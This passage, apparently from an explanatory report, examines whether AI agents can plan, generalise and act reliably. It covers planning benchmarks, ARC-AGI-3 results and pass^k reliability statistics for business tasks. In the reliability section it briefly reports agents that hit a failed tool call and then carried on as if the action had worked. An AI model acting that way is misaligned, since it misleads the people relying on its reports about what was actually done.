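Even if researchers succeed, the resulting agent would need supervision at first. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager and ignorant, who goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a learner would make beginners' mistakes that somebody would have to catch.

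### A planner and its checker

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the missing ability is planning. Planning means finding a sequence of steps that works, which can take a long search with many dead ends. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, however hard the problem. Kambhampati argues that it therefore can't really be searching, and that it instead recalls and adapts plans that resemble those in its training data. This often produces a good idea, but sometimes a plan that nobody could carry out. His group's experiments support this view, since renaming the objects in a puzzle made models much worse at solving it. He also doubts that asking a model to check its own plans helps much, because it judges them by the same kind of recall.

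Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, therefore divide the work. The model proposes a plan, and separate programs test it against explicit rules. Suppose the model drafts a hospital rota, and a checking program finds that a nurse has nine hours between a late shift and an early one, when the rule requires eleven. The program reports the error to the model, which drafts again, and the loop continues until a rota passes every test or the hospital gives up. This prevents a rota that breaks the rules from being accepted, even if the model plans poorly.

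The checker doesn't have to be a person, so the hospital could still issue the rota without anyone's approval. But somebody has to write the checker's rules first, and a checker for the kettle refund would probably have no rule about scorched sockets.

Reasoning models weakened part of the argument, because they write more steps for harder problems and so no longer use a fixed amount of computation. By 2025 Kambhampati had adjusted his account, arguing that when developers train a model on answers scored by a checking program, they build some of the program's knowledge into the model. If so, models should plan much better in fields where developers had such a program to train with, and keep producing plausible plans that fail in other fields.

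The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this account fairly well, since mathematics has the best checkers of any field. They also show how much a model can do once it has trained with a checker. A model that dependably found valid plans in an unfamiliar field, with no checker in its training or its harness, would count against Kambhampati. Optimists can also reply that he asks for too much. A shop or hospital that relies on a manager's approval has no guarantee either, and a second model that reviewed plans as well as the manager does would be good enough for most purposes.

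### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He thinks that language models lack a proper way of working out what their actions will cause. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 paper, describes a machine with a separate world model, which can be written in outline as

next state = f(current state, action)

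where f is something the machine learns from experience. To decide, the machine tries out sequences of actions in its imagination. It uses f to predict where each one leads, adds up the costs of the predicted states, and takes the first step of the cheapest sequence. Then it looks at what has happened and plans again. The manager with the damp ceiling does something similar when she compares waiting until Monday with paying for a plumber on Saturday.

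LeCun wants machines to learn largely from video what will happen next, and to predict a summary of the scene instead of every detail. For a stained ceiling, a machine would predict whether it will sag but not the exact shape of the stain. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models.

That estimate challenges Sutskever's argument, because it suggests that children learn quickly from words only after seeing an enormous amount. Sutskever's reply, as he told Patel, is that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, even though children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety. If LeCun is right, the right kind of video should close much of the gap, but if Sutskever is right, machines could watch as much as children do and still learn less from it.

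There is some evidence that LeCun's method works on a small scale. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a success for planning with a world model, but moving objects is still far from judging an insurance claim.

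Another of LeCun's arguments has aged badly. In talks from 2023 onwards he reasoned that if each word a model writes has a chance e of taking it off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model had a one in a thousand chance of making an error at each word, an answer of 5,000 words would be right less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Reasoning models do recover, and they have produced correct proofs that would be close to impossible if the calculation applied to them.

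Text alone probably also gives a model some picture of the world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Othello is a small game with exact rules, so the result shows that predicting sequences can produce a world model, but not that it produces a good model of physical objects or people.

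If LeCun is right, agents built on language will keep making poor forecasts wherever the consequences are physical or people seldom write them down. If an agent without a separate world model could foresee such consequences as well as an experienced builder, that would be strong evidence against his view. He has shown no sign of expecting such an agent, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

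### Rules that hold for any number

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In one early example, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it tended to return 1110, because it had learned each digit separately and the last digit had always been 0 in training. A person who had seen the same examples would usually guess that the output always equals the input.

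The rule that people see contains a variable, a place that any value can fill. Marcus argues that ordinary networks don't reliably learn such rules, so they do well on cases within the range of their training examples and fail on cases outside it. In his 2020 paper *The Next Decade in AI*, he proposes combining networks with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules, stored facts and programs that work the same way for every value. He expects larger networks to keep making strange errors in unfamiliar cases, and hybrids to do better.

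Developers have since built many hybrids. An agent that needs to multiply two long numbers can write a short program and run it, so the answer no longer depends on the network's arithmetic. In 2025 Marcus said that the success of models with such tools had vindicated him. That is partly fair, since many researchers had once dismissed hybrids. But these systems are far from the structured store of knowledge he had proposed, because the network still decides when to use a program and what to put in it. If every use of a tool counts as a symbolic method, it is hard to say what result could prove him wrong. A fairer test would be whether a network without tools can correctly apply newly stated rules to cases far from its training.

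For many decisions, following the rule isn't the difficult part. Marcus's remedy would stop an agent from miscounting the days since a delivery, but the agent could still overlook the scorched socket.

### Why delegation may stay slow

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument doesn't depend on AI lacking any one component. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around electric power, which took a generation. Similarly, developers have to turn a new AI method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread. Where mistakes are dangerous, one limit is how fast people can gain experience with the system in real use. Narayanan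 and Kapoor expect people to keep control throughout, with more and more human work consisting of specifying and supervising what AI does.

Reliability belongs to the product stage. In early 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that reliability, which concerns how a system fails, is a separate property from accuracy, which concerns how often it fails. Two agents might have the same accuracy, each getting 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong. If one agent's mistakes are all on foreign invoices, the firm can send only those to a clerk. If the other's mistakes could be anywhere, the clerk has to check all 1,000, so that agent saves much less work.

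Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability across the 14 models they tested, so they expect people to keep control for longer than you would expect from the accuracy scores. They also think people should keep control for longer. Someone who uses a coding assistant can reject a bad suggestion, but nobody reviews the output of an agent that runs an industrial plant by itself. The researchers want such agents to pass a reliability threshold before going into service, much as aircraft need certification.

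They acknowledge that their measures involve some subjective choices, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also acknowledge that very high accuracy might make reliability unimportant, because there would be hardly any failures left. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% for this to happen, and they don't believe that agents based on language models are on course for it.

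Rabanser and colleagues also reject a straight-line projection of the trend, which would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of when AI agents will gain each extra nine of reliability. On METR's curve, cutting the odds of failure tenfold on a task of fixed length requires a horizon 10^(1/β) times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 has a β of 0.58, which makes that about 53 times, or 5.7 doublings. Each extra nine would take 1.4 years if horizons double every 89 days, 2.1 years at 131 days and 3.1 years at 196 days. An agent that now succeeds at some job 99% of the time would reach 99.999% in roughly four, six or nine years. These estimates are rough because they share the limits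 of METR's curve. Still, someone who fully accepts the optimists' trend can expect the most dangerous decisions to need human approval for several more years, although the trend gives little reason to wait on decisions where 99% is enough.

Amodei answers that adoption is slower than invention but still very fast. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said large companies were adopting its coding agent more slowly than start-ups, because they had to consult lawyers and change security permissions, but much faster than they usually adopt new technology. These figures are evidence against the comparison with electricity, but they are less informative about independent decisions, since a company pays for a coding agent whether or not an engineer reviews everything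 it writes.

Patel doubts that slow institutions explain much. Companies hire people all the time, even though an AI system could read in minutes what a recruit takes months to learn, and a proven worker, unlike an AI system, can't be copied. If firms still prefer the recruit, he suggests, the models must lack something the recruit has. This is an objection to Amodei, but it also bears on *AI as Normal Technology*. Once developers fix unreliability, delegation should speed up sharply if that was the main obstacle, but stay slow if the obstacle is laws and habits.

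Narayanan and Kapoor's case would weaken if reliability rose in step with accuracy in newer models, or if a hospital, bank or power company stopped requiring human approval for serious decisions and kept as good a record as before. If firms dropped approval early and their records got worse, the two would have been wrong to forecast that people will keep control, but their advice that people should keep it would look stronger. Neither man seems to have changed his view much during 2026. The reliability work presented its findings as tentative but kept the main claim, and METR's November results did not surprise Kapoor.

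## Can models reason and plan in unfamiliar situations?

Kambhampati's view that language models recall plans instead of working them out rested on tests that were easy to repeat. His group built PlanBench, a set of planning problems with a program that checks whether a proposed plan works. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that none of these had more than five blocks or needed more than 16 steps. The models of the time still could not solve these small problems reliably. When researchers renamed everything so that the problems no longer mentioned blocks or stacks, the models failed almost completely. Names shouldn't matter to a solver that works from the rules alone, so the doubters expected models to plan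 badly in situations that their training data didn't cover.

### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models did better on such problems, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) examined how far the improvement went. It used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two were a checkers puzzle and a version of Blocksworld.

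Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked the moves. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and they wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds of model solved none. For the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to break down at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limit.

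The models did little better at the Tower of Hanoi when they were given the full method and only had to follow it. The length of a solution was a poor guide to whether a model would find it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, which would fit Kambhampati's account.

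### The argument about the format

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the test format had caused much of the failure. Claude Opus did most of the writing, but Lawsen spotted Apple's most embarrassing mistake, which was including river crossings that had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles.

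Lawsen also pointed out that Tower of Hanoi answers quickly become very long as disks are added. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than Apple's limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, their programs were nearly always right, though there were few trials.

Apple's researchers revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, but stood by their main result. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's count, and models failed at that size too, usually going wrong at around move 40 of 255. This is good evidence against the claim that the models ran out of space or cut their answers short, because they made wrong moves rather than leaving moves out. The researchers also reran DeepSeek-R1 without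 the usual randomness in its choice of words, and it collapsed slightly earlier. They compared letting models write programs to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the student's working.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out answer length as the cause of failure, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request where the last had ended. The model still failed at around eight disks, which supports Apple's claim. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which counts against it. The model also had little trouble with the smallest crossings, which weakens Apple's fallback argument that models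 already failed with three pairs. It struggled only with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

Apple's finding still holds, but more narrowly. The models of early 2025 could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so they didn't lack the method, but they made mistakes when they carried out the moves themselves. Following a known method reliably is a different skill from finding a plan that nobody has supplied.

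### Finding a plan

Corrêa and colleagues tested the second skill more directly. Their problems are in a formal language that lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. Suppose a truck and a parcel are in Paris, and the parcel has to get to London. This plan works:

| Step | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
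|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | The truck and the parcel are in the same city | The parcel is in the truck |
| Drive to London | A route connects the truck's city to London | The truck is in London |
| Unload the parcel | The parcel is in the truck | The parcel is in London |

A checking program goes through the plan in order. At each step it tests the conditions and updates the situation, and at the end it compares the situation with the goal. If a model planned to drive the truck to London before loading the parcel, the checker would reject the plan at the second step, because the parcel would still be in Paris.

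For the experiment, the researchers generated 360 new and much larger problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models could not use tools, and any valid plan counted, even an inefficient one.

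For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, programs that experts wrote specifically to search for plans, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. LAMA, the usual baseline in this research, solved 204 problems. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the competition, solved 227 and 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, solved 245.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231, but GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93.

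| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
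| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools on the way to a job) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering parcels) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, but it solved only about half as many Rovers problems. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any model did. So the best language model of early 2026 was about as good as specialised software at these problems, but not clearly better.

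That is still a remarkable change. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none after the scrambling. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had probably met all eight domains in training, although the problems themselves were new. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport even with random names. For example, it worked out from the grid and the pushing that it was playing Sokoban. It never recognised the other four domains. Scrambling the names made it lose seven problems in each group of four, whereas if it had depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost more in the group it didn't recognise. This is fairly good evidence that the model worked from the rules, although methods it had learned from familiar domains could have helped it without explicit recognition.

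These results are hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's original claim. They fit his later account better, because programs can check solutions to planning problems perfectly, and developers could have used such programs in training.

The models also need far more computing power to produce a plan. Classical planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A valid plan can still be a poor decision if it wastes steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt all the stacks from scratch, including those that were already partly right. Classical planners remain clearly ahead at finding the shortest plan.

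### Showing that no plan exists

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that planning consists of two abilities and that only one is improving. They gave 11 models 1,040 questions, of eight types, about planning problems. Some concern the next step, such as whether the truck can drive to London now, and where everything will be if it does. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether the parcel could ever end up in Rome, or what has to happen at some point in every successful plan.

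The researchers then looked for the statistical model that best explained which questions each AI model got right. The winner was

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's levels of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the parts are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of success is 19%, and raising the first to 0.99 brings it only to about 20%.

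Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at reasoning about the next step but hardly better at reasoning about everything that could happen. The hardest questions were about which actions could ever become possible. On these, the models were right only 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves, and 63% of the time when the questions were true-or-false, where guessing would give 50%.

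In another experiment, Qwen3.5-27B could use a list of the reachable situations but often couldn't make one. When the researchers gave it a complete and correct list, its score on questions about reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the formula suggests. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, while a single-ability model predicted 84.7%. Huang and colleagues also tested only small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. They accept that bigger commercial models might behave differently, so their flat line doesn't contradict Gemini's results.

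The test by Corrêa and colleagues gave credit for finding a plan, but never for recognising that no plan exists. Suppose a customer asks a shop whether an order can still arrive by Friday. An agent can justify answering "yes" by finding one workable route, but to justify "no" it must rule out all of them. An agent that is good at finding plans but bad at recognising when none exists will tend to give up too early or promise things that nobody can deliver.

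### Games without instructions

All of these problems came with rules and a goal, but most unfamiliar situations don't. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure the gap between human and machine learning, released a test that supplies neither. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 simple computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

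A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and the other 55 for a public competition.

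The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but individual people often fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

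level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical human needed and a is the number the AI system took. A system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%. One that takes 50 scores 4%, and the foundation stops the run there, at five times the human figure. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across all games.

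In April 2026 the foundation made the scoring slightly more lenient. Originally h came from the second-best human, but in at least one level that person's result was partly due to a lucky early choice, so the foundation switched to the median of the people who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a slightly poor result on another. (The formula in the paper squares the 1.15 and would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

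The rule change matters little for the trend. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best of the four models the foundation tested at launch scored 0.37% under the old rules. The best score under the new rules was 0.5%.

### From under 1% to 100%

The early failures came partly from poor reasoning, not only from misreading the screen or mishandling the controls. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' written reasoning with the right strategy for each public game, which the foundation's staff had written out. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the results. Both models noticed useful details but framed the problem wrongly. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another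 poured paint, but it never realised that it had to combine the two to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months after GPT-5.5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

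*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's features and 70.3% without them, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
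| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's own table, *Results*. The table's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match those Faisal gives for the providers' setups, so Fable probably got its score using Anthropic's features.

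The same table shows that few models can do this. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. A company that runs its agents on a cheaper model can't assume that model can work out an unfamiliar situation as the leading models can.

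### Why the harness matters so much

In the standard harness, the model chooses an action and can save notes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning before the next move. OpenAI's own setup preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long.

More thinking on each move can partly make up for losing the reasoning from earlier moves. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". It also cost less at every setting than in the standard harness.

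TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI had already objected to the older model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company ran its own test with reasoning preserved and got a much better result. The foundation replied that it needs one standard setup to compare models from different companies.

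Both are reasonable, because they address different questions. The foundation wants to know how much intelligence is in the model itself, and worries that people will build the solution into the harness. It had seen this happen with a harness from Duke University, which contained strategies that researchers had developed on a few of the games. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game, but stayed at 0% on another. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and the people in the human study could also remember their earlier thinking.

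The result with the provider's features is more relevant to someone deciding what to delegate, since an agent at work can use those features. But that result reflects both the model and its harness. If a firm runs the same model in software that discards its reasoning after each step, the agent may cope much worse with anything new.

The public competition gave similar evidence about memory. The first prize for papers went to a method that keeps a full record of what a model has seen and done, and lets the model search it with code. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the second-place team, reports a gap of 1.4 points between the two teams. These teams' systems are open source and run offline, though their designers built them for the contest.

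### How Astra learned the games

Astra succeeded through efficient play rather than brute force. At maximum effort with OpenAI's features, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it invented a compact code for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it still had to make. In a separate experiment that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

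This looks a lot like the world model that LeCun says language models lack, although Astra built it from symbols rather than video. It also challenges Sutskever's view that models generalise far worse than people, since a model learned new games here from less experience than most people need.

His supporters could reply that Astra may have practised on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests. When it checked Gemini 3 on one of them, the model used the test's standard number code for colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games. His supporters could also reply that the scoring favours machines because it counts actions but not thinking. The September run with the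 best score cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted.

Neither reply explains away a rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. The best models can now at least work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar world, which they could not do in the spring.

### What the games leave out

The foundation does not think that a perfect score amounts to human-level intelligence. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to release a successor in early 2027 that tests whether systems can come up with new ideas. It warns that its games are closed and deterministic, which limits how much they can show about decisions at work.

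In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who tries a key once knows what it does there. A shop that cuts its prices for a week and sells more kettles learns much less, because the weather may have turned cold or a competitor may have run out of stock. An agent running the shop has to judge how much to infer from one result and act on probabilities. A good score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are deterministic, is no evidence that an agent can do this.

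A closed game, like a mathematical conjecture, contains everything relevant to its solution. The player has to discover the goal, but there is one, and reaching it starts the next level. An agent handling the kettle complaint would get no similar signal if it overlooked the scorched socket.

Exploring is also safe in a game. A wrong key loses the player a few points, and some games have an undo button. An agent with access to a company's bank account can't safely press a payment button to find out what it does. It has to learn by reading, asking, or testing on a copy of the system, and recognise which actions are irreversible before taking any of them.

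## Do they get it right every time, and over many steps?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that solves a problem today may fail at the same problem tomorrow. Besides the average success rate, researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Pass@k is useful when one success is enough, as when an inventor needs one good idea, while pass^k is useful when every attempt must succeed, as when an agent handles a shop's refunds unsupervised.

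To estimate pass^k, researchers run an agent n times on a task and count c successes. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes, which *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that deal with users, writes as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to pick eight runs, and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. That is a poor guide to a single task, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

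### The arithmetic of long jobs

The same calculation applies to the steps of one job. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps at which half of attempts succeed | Steps at which 90% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
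| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

LeCun used this formula to argue that long answers were bound to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to argue more optimistically that small gains in accuracy on each step let an agent finish much longer jobs. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish jobs ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so time horizons can keep doubling while scores on short tests barely change.

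Both arguments assume that the error rate is fixed and that errors are never corrected. METR's data suggest that real tasks are less uniform. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)). For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was nearly 11. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so the agent fails some short ones and completes some very long ones.

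### When the same tasks fail every time

On METR's roughly two-hour tasks, GPT-5 always completed about a third and never completed another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 50%. But its chance of completing a randomly chosen task in all eight of eight attempts is about one in three, compared with 0.4% (0.5⁸) if its success rate were 50% on every task.

| Tasks with an average success rate of 50% | Eight successes in eight attempts at one task | At least one success in eight |
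|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 33% | 67% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% |

This helps an owner who gives the agent the same job every day, because a short trial will show which third the job belongs to. But if the agent gets eight different jobs in a row, each picked at random, its chance of getting all eight right is still 0.4%.

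The 33% is probably too high as well. METR ran each task only six times, and a task with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six runs 53% of the time. If the agent's true success rate is 95% on the third of tasks it always passed, the chance of eight successes falls to 22%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer series of runs on business tasks. Agents attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times, across retail, travel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. A second language model played the customer or employee, and gave details only when the agent asked for them. At the end of each run, a program compared the company's records with what they should have been, and failed the run if the agent had left something undone or made an extra change.

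| Model | Average success | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5's chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have managed 20 in a row about 0.03% of the time. Its real figure is far higher because it did many of the tasks correctly nearly every time. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra could do nearly half the tasks dependably and mostly failed at the others, while Kimi-K3 could do most tasks some of the time. An owner could therefore safely give Astra many more of the tested jobs than Kimi-K3.

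Most failures began when an agent used a tool. The agent looked up a record and found nothing, or tried an action whose conditions weren't met, and then failed to recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues put 97% of Astra's failures in this group. They ran the models at medium reasoning effort and capped the length of each reply, so the figures may understate what the models can do. Astra's average was below that of the much older GPT-5.4, at 65.4%, which is a reason to suspect that the settings lowered Astra's score.

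A model's dependability in one job was a poor guide to its dependability in another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at the retail tasks but only 8% of attempts at the car insurance tasks, much as Sutskever would expect if an agent made for handling refunds were used for insurance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% and 66%, a much smaller gap.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

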